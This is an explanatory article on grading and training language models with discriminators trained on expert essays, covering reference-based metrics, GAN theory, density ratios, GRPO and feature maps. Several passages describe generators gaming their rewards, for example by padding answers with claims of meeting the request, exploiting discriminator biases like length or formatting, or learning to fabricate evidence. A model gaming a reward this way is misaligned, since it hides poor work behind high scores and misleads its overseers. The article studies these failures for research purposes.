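# Grading open-ended language-model work with discriminators trained on expert examples

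## The problem of grading work that has no answer key

A discriminator is a model that learns to tell two sources of work apart. If the sources are human experts and a language model, the discriminator can grade a new text by how closely it resembles the experts' work. These grades can also be used to train the language model. The method began with image generation in 2014 and worked poorly on text for years. Researchers returned to it in 2025 and 2026 because the most effective way to train language models to reason relied on a *verifier*, a program or rule that checks an answer directly. Unit tests can check code and a known result can check a sum, but nothing comparable can check a market analysis or a research synthesis. Much of the field now works on such long texts. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate them, classified around half of the 2025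 papers at the main computational-linguistics venues as studies of long-form generation.

### One essay and its many good answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a 1,500-word essay on whether a large city should make its public transport free, and twelve transport economists each write an answer. Each answer is an *expert reference*, a piece of expert work on the same prompt. Some argue for free transport and others against it. One focuses on congestion, another on what the city could have bought with the lost fares. All twelve are good, and no two share a paragraph. A language model, the *generator*, then writes a thirteenth essay, and someone wants to know how good it is.

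Exact match works for grading arithmetic. It compares an answer with a stored one and returns 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. If the stored answer is one economist's essay, exact match returns 0 for the generator's essay and also for the other eleven economists' essays.

Word overlap is a less strict test. ROUGE, a family of scores common in summarisation research, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU does something similar for translation. In both tasks, the source text determines most of what a good output must contain, but the essay prompt determines very little, so word overlap misjudges essays in two ways.

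When wording is compared with a reference, good work can score low. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that this happens even to a paraphrase with identical meaning, and an excellent essay against free transport will share few phrases with a reference in favour of it. Unrelated or weaker answers can also score higher than good ones. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) examined ROUGE-L on paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum. For a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4 and the human reference answer scored 18.6. The paper's own system also outscored the human references, but volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer in 68 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the system's settings, and the system's answer in 14 to 17 percent.

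Longer texts have the same problem. *FirstPass* (2026) compared systems that write peer reviews of scientific papers, and the best ROUGE-L score went to a model that relied on stock reviewing phrases and whose reviews ran to about 1,000 words, less than half the length of human reviews. In an extreme case, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues built a crude model for *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019) that picks each word based on the four words before it. Its sentences were very poor, but it scored 20.67 on BLEU, against 20.73 for real news text.

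BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, which helps it recognize paraphrases. But *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports that reference-based scores, whether they compare words or meaning, correlate poorly with human preference on long outputs. Comparing meaning also doesn't help when an economist argues well for the opposite side from the reference essay. All these scores treat one expert essay as the target, although it is only one sample from a large and varied set of good answers.

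### Other ways to get a grade

Human experts can grade work that has no answer key, but they are slow. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts graded six models' answers to 413 open-ended business questions. Each question took an evaluator about five hours, and the whole study took more than 4,000 hours. The best model met the passing standard on 56.9 percent of the questions, while expert-written answers, which other experts graded blind on a subset of 33 questions, met it 92.4 percent of the time. But two experts often ranked the same answers differently. The correlation between their rankings was 0.34, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

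Experts can't grade fast enough to supply a training signal. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained generators with a discriminator for two passes over 200,000 prompts, which required scoring at least 400,000 new responses. At five minutes per response, a human grader would need more than 33,000 hours.

A reward model is one of several automatic ways to grade work that has no answer key. It is trained on pairs of texts that people have ranked, and it predicts which text a person would prefer. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from roughly 200,000 such pairs, only 30,000 of them about writing. They warn that generators learn to exploit these models, for instance by adding long explanations of how well a text meets the request.

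An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades from a prompt alone. This method needs no special training data, but it relies on the judge's preferences matching the experts', and the verdicts can depend on irrelevant details. When Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of texts in both orders, it favoured the first text about 60 percent of the time.

Rubrics split the grade into a checklist that a person or an LLM judge can apply. The *EuroExec* evaluators agreed with each other somewhat better on checklists (0.43) than on overall rankings. But someone must write down in advance what a good answer contains, five to ten criteria per question in that study, and a strong argument that nobody foresaw gets no credit.

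The least demanding substitute uses no grader. The generator writes out some reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the expert's answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) cites two such methods as alternatives to its own. For a 1,500-word essay, this again ties the reward to a single target, because the probability depends on the economist's exact wording.

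### A game between two models

The discriminator learns to tell the economists' essays from the generator's. Whoever assembles the training data already knows the source of each essay, so nobody has to rank texts or write criteria. The method does need a stock of expert work, and it depends even more on the assumption that work resembling the experts' tends to be good.

In the basic version, the discriminator takes in the prompt and one essay and outputs the probability that an expert wrote it. It is trained to raise that probability for the economists' essays and lower it for the generator's, while the generator is trained to raise it for its own essays. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this scheme and compared the two models to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. The paper proved that, for models of unlimited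 capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator produces data with exactly the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator's ideal output depends only on how likely a text is under each source, so it then returns one half for everything. For the transport essay, the generator would have to argue for and against in the same proportions as the economists, with the same spread of arguments, rather than converge on one excellent essay.

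People use discriminators for two jobs that are easily confused. One is grading finished work, such as scoring essays so that a person can compare two models or pick the best of several drafts. The other is supplying the *reward*, the number that the generator is trained to increase.

A reward only has to separate better from worse among the generator's current drafts, whereas a grade has to mean the same thing next month and for a different writer. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator returns one half for every essay and can no longer grade them. Training also rewards the generator for exploiting the discriminator's errors. If the discriminator overrates essays with many subheadings, a generator that receives hundreds of thousands of rewards will probably take advantage of that, but an economist who never sees the scores will not.

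### The training terms

The simplest way to learn from the twelve essays is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the generator to give a higher probability to each word of an expert essay, given the prompt and the expert's preceding words. When the generator writes on its own, however, it continues from its own words. Small mistakes can lead it into passages unlike anything in the expert essays, where more mistakes become likely. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) note in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this problem grows with the length of the text. Fine-tuning can also teach the generator to copy wording without matching quality. Chi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned generator shared more short word sequences with the texts it was trained to imitate than a discriminator-trained one did, but received lower quality scores from an LLM judge.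 A finished essay also contains little of the thinking that led to it, so the generator has little of that thinking to imitate.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the generator on text it has sampled itself. The generator writes an essay, a scorer returns a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded essays more probable. Where a verifier exists, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, but this doesn't specify how the task should be done. In the bug-fixing experiments in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), generators trained with a pass-or-fail reward often rewrote the whole program, while fine-tuned ones made small, human-looking edits that frequently failed. A discriminator can replace a missing verifier or, as in that paper, supplement an existing one.

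Much of the recent work uses an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For one prompt the generator writes a group of essays, and each receives a reward R. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* A for each essay i, which determines how far the update raises or lowers the probability of that essay's words:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

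Suppose four essays receive rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.15) gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, so the update favours the fourth essay over the others. Four equal rewards would provide no signal, but rewards ten times smaller would give the same advantages. A discriminator that rates every draft as obviously machine-written can therefore still provide a useful signal if its small differences in score reflect real differences between the drafts. If they are noise, dividing by the standard deviation scales the noise up to the size of a real signal.

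The last piece is the *KL penalty*, which keeps the generator near its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is calculated here as the average of log(probability now / probability under the starting model) over text that the current generator writes. Training multiplies this average by a constant β and subtracts the result from the reward. According to Cai and colleagues, each answer ideally ends up with its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.1 and one essay's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of the first essay's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. A larger β makes this factor smaller. An essay that the starting model would almost never write needs a very large advantage in reward to become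 likely, which guards against high-scoring gibberish but also limits how much the generator can improve.

### From images to essays

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their generative adversarial networks (GANs) on images of digits, faces and objects. Ho and Ermon applied the approach to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Their discriminator compared an expert's actions with a learner's on nine simulated control tasks, and its output served as the learner's reward in place of the missing one. On a walking humanoid, the learner matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while supervised imitation never got above 60 percent of expert performance.

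GANs were harder to apply to text than to images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed slightly. An image discriminator can therefore show the generator which small changes would improve its output, while a text discriminator can't. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by using the discriminator's score on a finished text as a reinforcement-learning reward. It scored half-written text by completing it several times and averaging the results. Many variants followed, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that ordinary likelihood-trained models beat them once the experimenter tuned the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The GANs tended towards *mode collapse*, producing a narrow range of outputs, and the usual tests missed it because a model that repeats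 one good sentence gets a perfect BLEU score. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also describe noisy gradient estimates and an early phase of training in which every fake is so obvious that whole-text scores give the generator nothing to learn from.

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021; first appeared in 2020) started with pretrained language models for both the generator and the discriminator, and had the discriminator compare a human text with a generated one. On two tasks with a given context, where texts averaged about eleven words, human raters preferred its output to that of a fine-tuned model by 60 to 35 percent and 61 to 23 percent. On two tasks without a context, the raters showed no significant preference.

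Progress from eleven-word outputs to essays came more from better starting models than from a new principle. In 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues used adversarial imitation on language models of up to 3 billion parameters, and still needed fine-tuned starting points and extra loss terms to keep it stable. By 2025, a generator was fluent before adversarial training began, so its drafts were no longer obvious fakes. The discriminator could start as a copy of the same language model, which could read a prompt and a long answer together. In the version by Cai and colleagues, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Researchers have since reported gains over fine-tuning on chat, poetry and stories, and some now work on narrower questions. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, is about which of the generator's drafts the discriminator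 should train on.

These newer experiments differ in who supplies the expert examples, which matters for the economists. Chi and colleagues use GPT-5 as the "expert", and a stronger model is a far cheaper source of references than twelve professionals. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 simulated control agents and found that the design choices that worked best with machine-made demonstrations were often different from those that worked best with human ones. Robot control is very different from essay writing, but this finding is a reason to be careful about applying results from model-written references to human experts.

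## What a discriminator's score measures

The basic discriminator outputs the probability that an expert wrote an essay, and the training loss determines what that probability should be. For example, suppose only three essays about free public transport are possible: a careful one, a mixed one with some weak arguments, and one that rests on fabricated evidence. Experts write them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the generator writes them with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

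### The ideal score

The standard choice is the *cross-entropy loss*. If D(y) is the score for essay y, the loss is −log D(y) when an expert wrote the essay and −log(1 − D(y)) when the generator did, with natural logarithms. A score of 0.5 costs 0.69 in either case, while a score of 0.01 for an expert's essay costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Write expert(y) and generator(y) for the probabilities that each source produces essay y. If half of the training essays come from each source, the lowest average loss comes from choosing, for each essay separately, the score that maximises

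expert(y) × log D(y) + generator(y) × log(1 − D(y))

As D(y) rises, the first term grows at the rate expert(y)/D(y) and the second shrinks at the rate generator(y)/(1 − D(y)). The maximum lies where the two rates are equal. Solving for the score gives the ideal discriminator, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in their original paper:

D*(y) = expert(y) / (expert(y) + generator(y))

The careful essay scores 0.70/0.90 = 0.78, the mixed one 0.25/0.55 = 0.45 and the fabricated one 0.05/0.55 = 0.09. A good examiner would rank them in the same order, but the formula doesn't include quality. The fabricated essay scores low only because the generator writes it ten times as often as the experts do.

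The score can be converted to the *density ratio*, expert(y)/generator(y), and back, because D*/(1 − D*) equals that ratio. Here the ratios are 3.5, 0.83 and 0.1. Multiplying the generator's probability for each essay by its ratio gives the experts' probability (for example, 0.20 × 3.5 = 0.70). This is the main theoretical reason for using a discriminator as a reward. Training under a KL penalty ideally multiplies each essay's starting probability by exp(reward/β), so a reward of β × log(expert/starting model) would make the model's probabilities match the experts'. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) bases a training method for image generators on this fact.

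D* is a true probability of expert authorship only if experts wrote half of the essays. If the training data contain eight generated drafts for every expert essay and nobody reweights them, the ideal scores fall to 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, in the same order as before. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works through the same problem for AI-text detectors. If a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of human essays and 95 percent of AI essays, but only 1 percent of the essays are AI-generated, then only about 16 percent of the essays it flags are AI-generated.

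### Scores from pairs of essays

Another common design trains the discriminator on pairs of essays, one written by an expert and one generated. The discriminator gives each essay a score r, which can be any number, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking, the odds that essay i, rather than essay j, is the expert's are exp(r(i) − r(j)).

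To find the ideal difference, take a pair made up of the careful essay and the fabricated one. The expert wrote the careful essay and the generator the fabricated one with probability 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. The reverse happens with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. Given this pair, the odds are 35 to 1 that the careful essay is the expert's, so the ideal difference in scores is log 35, or about 3.56. The same reasoning applies to every pair, and a single formula satisfies all of them at once:

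r*(y) = log[expert(y) / negatives(y)] + c

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves this for any finite set of responses that both sources can produce. The *negatives* are the generated texts that the trainer pairs with expert ones. If they all come from the current generator, the density ratio in the formula is the same as before, and the three essays score 1.25 + c, −0.18 + c and −2.30 + c.

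The constant c is the same for every essay on one prompt but can differ between prompts, because the loss never compares essays on different prompts. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the drafts on each prompt, so c has no effect on training. It does affect grading, because if an essay on transport scores 2 and an essay on housing scores 1, the scores don't show which is better. A person can still compare two models by their average scores if both models answer the same prompts and the same discriminator grades them, since every c then cancels.

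### A score relative to one generator

The formula for D* has the generator in its denominator, so the score of an unchanged essay changes whenever the generator changes. The table gives the ideal scores of the three essays against four generators.

| Generator's probabilities (careful, mixed, fabricated) | Careful | Mixed | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 (the original generator) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
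| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (partly trained) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (matches the experts) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.19, 0.01 (more careful than the experts) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Once the generator matches the experts, the fabricated essay scores 0.5, the same as the careful one. The result is worse in the last row, where the generator fabricates evidence less often than the experts do and the ideal discriminator gives the fabricated essay the highest score of the three. A generator trained on these scores would learn to fabricate more, until it did so in 5 percent of its essays, because the discriminator's target is the experts' whole mix of essays, including the bad ones.

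A score compares the experts with one generator at one point in its training, or, for a pairwise score, with whichever negatives the trainer chose, so it can't serve as an absolute grade. In an example from *Persistent Negatives*, the ideal scores of two kinds of answer differ by 2.77 when all the negatives are the current generator's drafts, but by 2.01 when half come from a store of earlier drafts, although neither answer has changed. Cai and colleagues saw something similar in practice, where their discriminator could prefer vastly different answers at different points in training.

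The expert side of the ratio is just as specific. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, citing a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the figure dropped to 11.6 percent. At least some of the errors occurred because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language also tend to choose predictable words. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for one graduate-admission test that separated human and machine essays almost perfectly, without disadvantaging non-native speakers. These detectors are old, but the contrast suggests that a discriminator is safer when its references come from the same kind of writer and task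 as the essays it will grade.

The ratio also determines which faults a discriminator can detect. Suppose 30 percent of the economists' essays and 30 percent of the generator's confuse average cost with marginal cost, regardless of the essays' other qualities. The confusion multiplies the density ratio by 0.30/0.30 = 1, so an essay with this mistake scores the same as an otherwise identical essay without it. More training data won't help, because the mistake gives no information about whether an economist or the generator wrote the essay.

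Harmless differences, on the other hand, can change the score a great deal. Suppose that 90 percent of the experts' essays but only 10 percent of the generator's use British spelling, again independently of everything else. British spelling then multiplies the ratio by nine, and American spelling divides it by nine. Against the original generator, the fabricated essay in British spelling scores 0.47 and the careful essay in American spelling scores 0.28. The ideal discriminator weights a property by how well it separates the two sources, which may have little to do with how much the property matters to a reader.

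### What the accuracy can show

For each essay, the best possible discriminator picks the source that writes it more often, so it is wrong whenever the other source wrote it. If the two sources are equally common, each essay adds half the smaller of its two probabilities to the error rate. In the example, the error rate is ½ × (0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.25, so the best accuracy is 0.75.

The general formula uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.45) = 0.50. The smaller of two numbers equals half of their sum minus half of their difference, and summing this over all essays gives

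best accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

No discriminator, however large, can beat this limit, because the essay doesn't contain the missing information. Perfect accuracy would require that no essay could come from both sources. Longer essays can contain more evidence and so raise the limit, but Schnell notes that the formula alone doesn't guarantee this.

The limit applies to a discriminator that judges one essay at a time. If the ideal discriminator in the example instead compares an expert essay with a generated one, and guesses at random when they are of the same kind, it is right 80.5 percent of the time. The accuracies of single-essay and pairwise discriminators are therefore not directly comparable, even when the essays come from the same two sources.

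High accuracy on new essays is good evidence that the two sources differ, because even an ideal discriminator could only guess if they were the same. In one training run in *Persistent Negatives*, the discriminator trained with the standard pairwise method averaged 89.4 percent accuracy on the generator's fresh drafts, so it could still easily distinguish them from GPT-5's responses. Accuracy in the same run once fell to 41.4 percent. An ideal discriminator would average at least 50 percent, so a drop this large probably means the discriminator had temporarily fallen behind the changing generator.

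Accuracy near one half is harder to interpret, because either the generator matches the experts or the discriminator is too weak to find the difference. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a generator can reduce the discriminator to guessing while the generator's distribution remains arbitrarily far from the real one by any standard measure. In the simplest case, the generator has memorised the training essays. A discriminator trained on those essays can't tell its output from them, even though the generator can't produce anything else that an expert might write.

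A discriminator can also be weak by design. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) reduce each response to eight numbers: another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, five numbers for its topics, and its length. Their discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. They show that the best such discriminator scores every response 0.5 exactly when all these quantities have the same averages in both sources. Fabricated evidence would affect the score only if it changed one of the eight numbers, most likely the helpfulness rating.

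A more powerful discriminator reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it, because nobody knows how close a real discriminator is to the ideal one. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) proposed the lowest possible classification error as a measure of how good a text generator is. It also noted that estimating the total variation distance takes an impractical number of samples when the data have many dimensions, as whole texts do. It therefore classified texts by two numbers, a human judgement and the probability the model gave to the text.

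Even high accuracy at telling expert responses from generated ones may be a poor guide to how well a discriminator ranks one generator's drafts. Wiliński and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the expert and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, as the generator. Their discriminator scored a random expert response above a random generated one 83 percent of the time for responses addressed to adults and 91 percent for those addressed to children. When they used it to choose the best of 16 drafts from the generator, an LLM judge preferred the chosen draft to a random one in 58 percent of the comparisons that produced a winner.

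The paper suggests that the gain was probably small because the drafts were very similar. But distinguishing expert work from generated drafts also uses different information from choosing between drafts. If every generated draft shares a habit, a discriminator can reach high accuracy by detecting that habit alone, but this doesn't help it choose between drafts. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* raises the same concern about image discriminators, which may achieve a low error rate by detecting irrelevant artefacts and still estimate the density ratio poorly.

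### The score as an inferred reward

Cai and colleagues derive a discriminator differently, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. This method infers a reward that would explain expert behaviour, rather than searching for good behaviour under a given reward. They want the reward that makes a generator trained on it with a KL penalty as likely as possible to produce the expert answers.

By the same KL-penalty formula, once the generator has fully trained on a reward r, the logarithm of its probability for an expert answer a is

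log start(a) + r(a)/β − log Z

where start(a) is the starting model's probability and Z is the rescaling factor. Now adjust the parameters of the reward to increase this quantity. The first term doesn't depend on them. The second contributes the gradient of the reward at the expert answer, divided by β. Z is a sum over every possible answer, but the gradient of log Z simplifies to an average over the answers that the trained generator writes, again divided by β. Averaged over the expert data, the result is

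gradient = (1/β) × (average gradient of r over expert answers − average gradient of r over generated answers)

Each step raises the reward for what experts write and lowers it for what the generator writes. If the reward is a separate number for each of the three essays, the first step changes these numbers in proportion to 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50 for the careful essay, 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 for the mixed one and 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45 for the fabricated one. The changes stop when the generator writes each essay as often as the experts do. At that point the reward equals β × log(expert/starting model) plus a constant. This is the density ratio again, with the starting model in the denominator.

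Supervised fine-tuning also maximises the likelihood of expert answers, but directly. Using a discriminator instead helps with generators that reason before they answer. Such a generator could reach the same essay through an enormous number of chains of reasoning, and the essay's likelihood is the sum over all of them, which is impractical to compute. The gradient above avoids this sum because it can be estimated from expert answers and sampled ones alone. In practice, Cai and colleagues sample from the current generator rather than from one that has finished training on the current reward, so they follow the gradient only approximately.

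In the simplest version of the method, the reward for an answer is the probability that the discriminator labels it "expert". Lowering that probability for a generated answer is the same as raising the probability of the correct label, so the discriminator's gradient becomes that of ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike with cross-entropy, the discriminator does best by always choosing the likelier source, so its ideal scores for the three essays are 1, 0 and 0. Its accuracy is still 0.75, but the mixed essay and the fabricated one now get the same reward. A partly trained discriminator would probably give scores between these extremes and the cross-entropy ones.

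The two derivations also imply different endpoints for training. In the inverse-reinforcement-learning account, the final reward is still higher for the careful essay, and this balances the KL penalty, which pulls the generator towards the starting model. In the other, an ideal discriminator that stays optimal as the generator changes gives every essay 0.5 once the generator matches the experts exactly, so nothing balances the penalty. The generator should then settle between the experts and its starting point. Wiliński and colleagues caution that the penalty limits the distribution-matching interpretation of their method. The remaining gap from the experts should be small when β is small, and *Persistent Negatives* uses a β of 0.001.

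### When each prompt has one expert essay

All these results assume that the discriminator can represent any function and has unlimited examples from both sources. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator converges to the experts' distribution also requires the discriminator to reach its optimum after every change to the generator. They warned that training it that far on a finite dataset would make it overfit.

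Hoang, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) explained in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that two finite samples of complex data almost never share an item, even if they come from the same distribution. The same is true of 1,500-word essays. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore minimise its training loss by giving 1 to every reference in its training data and 0 to every generated text, however good or bad the generator is. When the generator has matched the experts, the correct score is 0.5, but the training loss still pushes the scores towards 1 and 0. In their tests on simple two-dimensional data, a larger sample did not solve this problem.

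*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes experiments that froze an image generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator learned to tell generated images from real ones with 100 percent accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator's images were already very good.

Language-model training usually provides only one expert response per prompt. Wiliński and colleagues collect one per prompt for each audience, and *Persistent Negatives* pairs one GPT-5 response with eight drafts from the generator. A single essay can't show that experts write carefully 70 percent of the time, or how economists divide over free transport. If the only reference essay opposes free transport, a discriminator that memorises the training data may learn that opposing it is the expert answer to that prompt.

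The method can still work because one discriminator learns from many prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with one expert essay and one generated essay, and the probabilities from the example apply to all of them. The references will include about 700 careful, 250 mixed and 50 fabricated essays, and the generated essays about 200, 300 and 500. A discriminator that learns only to recognise these three kinds of essay, on any topic, will score them close to 0.78, 0.45 and 0.09. One that memorises individual essays will give 1 to all the references, including the 50 with fabricated evidence, and 0 to all the generated essays, including the 200 careful ones. Both can look successful on the training data, but on new prompts the first keeps its accuracy of about 75 percent, while the second has learned nothing that applies.

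A discriminator trained this way can learn only patterns that recur across prompts, such as how experts handle evidence or structure an argument. The split of opinion among transport economists is specific to one prompt, so estimating it would take several references on that prompt, like the twelve essays in the original example.

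## What the discriminator is shown and how it decides

A discriminator can learn any pattern that recurs across prompts, including patterns unrelated to quality. Its designers influence which patterns it learns by choosing its inputs and the form of its output.

### Text that gives the source away

The simplest input is the prompt followed by the complete response, which is what Chi and colleagues use. Without the prompt, a discriminator could not tell whether a good essay was on the assigned topic. There is some evidence that discriminators use information about the task. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a language model to play the human user in conversations with an AI assistant, and a discriminator rewarded it for resembling real users. The discriminator read the user's messages and a description of the user's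 task. In one run the researchers dropped the separate reward for covering the whole task, and the simulated users still conveyed 89.8 percent of the task's parts, compared with 76.0 percent before reinforcement learning. Real users convey nearly all of their task, so the discriminator probably learned to treat omissions as a sign of simulation.

The same discriminator was not shown the assistant's replies, because the assistants in the real conversations wrote in a different style from the one in the simulations, and this difference alone separated the two sets perfectly. A score based on it would not have helped train the simulated user, which can't change how the assistant writes.

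A generator's written reasoning causes a similar problem, because finished expert work doesn't include any. In the bug-fixing experiments by Damani and colleagues, the human examples contained only repaired code, so the researchers removed the generator's reasoning before showing its answers to the discriminator. Otherwise, the discriminator could have identified the generator's answers just by the presence of reasoning, and the generator could have raised its reward by not reasoning. Cai and colleagues also show their discriminator only the final answers. As a result, good reasoning earns a reward only if it improves the answer.

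### Shortcuts in essays

Even a finished essay contains many clues to its source that no reader would care about. Damani and colleagues warn that a discriminator given raw text may rely on verbosity, word choice or formatting. For the economists' essays, the likeliest shortcuts are these:

| Shortcut | How it could identify the source | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Economists write 1,500 words and the generator writes 900 | Set the same word limit for both and discard texts that miss it |
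| Formatting | The generator uses subheadings and bullet points, while the economists write plain paragraphs | Convert everything to plain text |
| Citation style | The economists all follow one journal's format | Convert all citations to one format, or replace them with a neutral marker |
| Topic | The expert essays come from a transport journal and the generated ones from a general list of prompts | Compare essays written for the same prompt |
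| Date of writing | The economists mention the fares and events of an earlier year | Use recent essays, or give the generator source material from that year |

Most of these remedies match the references to the generated work, so that the discriminator can't use the shortcut to tell them apart. Matching doesn't require new expert work. For their poetry experiments, Cai and colleagues took roughly 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each one, so that each expert poem had generated poems on the same subject to go with it. The same approach would work for published essays, although the expert and generated essays would still differ in date. A prompt written afterwards may also omit instructions that the original author had to follow, such as a journal's word limit.

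Correctness can be matched too. Damani and colleagues train their discriminator only on generated work that has passed the verifier. Otherwise the discriminator could succeed by recognising obviously wrong answers, which the verifier already catches.

Matching removes useful information when the property matters to readers. If the economists write shorter essays because they leave out padding, a shared word limit hides one of their strengths. Replacing citations with a marker removes differences in citation style, but it also hides whether the cited papers exist.

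### Feature maps

A *feature map* removes shortcuts more thoroughly by reducing each text to a description of chosen properties, which is all the discriminator reads. The formula for the ideal score still applies, except that each probability now covers all essays with the same description. Those essays all receive the same score, however much their full texts differ.

Damani and colleagues compared a discriminator that read full stories with one that read summaries. They trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on 25,000 prompts, each paired with a popular human-written story from Reddit. The generator earned a reward only when an LLM judge preferred its story to the human one, and the discriminator's score set the size of that reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote the summaries, which covered plot and structure, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality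 in at most three sentences each.

The discriminator that read full stories relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely during training. This probably happened because each model kept reacting to the other. If human stories are longer than generated ones, the discriminator rewards length and the generator writes more. Once the generator overshoots, the retrained discriminator rewards shorter stories and the generator writes less, so length can keep swinging without the stories improving. When the discriminator read the descriptions instead, training was more stable and the generator did better with the judge.

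This is only one task, and the descriptions did more than hide the length. Gemini was asked to assess the depth of the characters, point out plot holes and evaluate originality, so the discriminator received criticism as well as a summary. The same Gemini model also served as the judge during training, so part of the higher reward may have come from showing the discriminator the judge model's own assessments. Cutting all the stories to the same length and changing nothing else would have been a cleaner test of the length problem.

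Wiliński and colleagues use a much narrower feature map, the eight numbers described earlier, but length is one of the eight and still caused problems. They trained a fine-tuned generator against a discriminator that they either froze or kept updating. With length included, an LLM judge preferred the trained generator to the original model in 58.1 percent of decided comparisons with a frozen discriminator and 85.8 percent with an updated one. Without length, the figures were 83.7 and 84.6 percent, so dropping that feature removed nearly all the harm from freezing the discriminator.

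### What a summary hides

Suppose a generated essay reports that bus journeys rose by 20 percent after a city abolished fares, and concludes that car traffic must have fallen. This doesn't follow, because the new passengers may have walked or cycled before. A short description of the essay would probably mention a clear thesis, some evidence and a conclusion in favour of free transport, much like a description of an essay that supported its conclusion with traffic counts. The faulty inference can affect the discriminator's decision only if the summarising model detects it and includes it in the description's few sentences.

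In the three-essay example, suppose the discriminator sees a summary instead of the full text, and the summary doesn't reveal that evidence is fabricated. The careful essay and the fabricated one then have the same description. The experts produce that description with probability 0.75 and the original generator with probability 0.70, so both essays score 0.75/1.45 = 0.52. The mixed essay's weak arguments still show in its summary, so it scores 0.45 as before. The fabricated essay, which scored 0.09 on its full text, now scores higher than the mixed one. The discriminator's best possible accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.525, and the generator is no longer penalized for fabricating evidence.

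Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features strongly influences what the generator learns to match. They add that designing a feature map now mostly means writing a good prompt for the model that extracts the features. For essays, the prompt could ask for a list of each claim and the evidence offered for it, which would preserve more of the argument than a general description would.

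A discriminator can also score a text in parts. The one in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) scores separate slices of a chain of reasoning, so a bad step can lower the score of its own slice. However, it rates whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it resembles an expert's. Slicing an essay could also separate an inference on page four from the evidence on page one that it depends on.

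### A number or written reasoning

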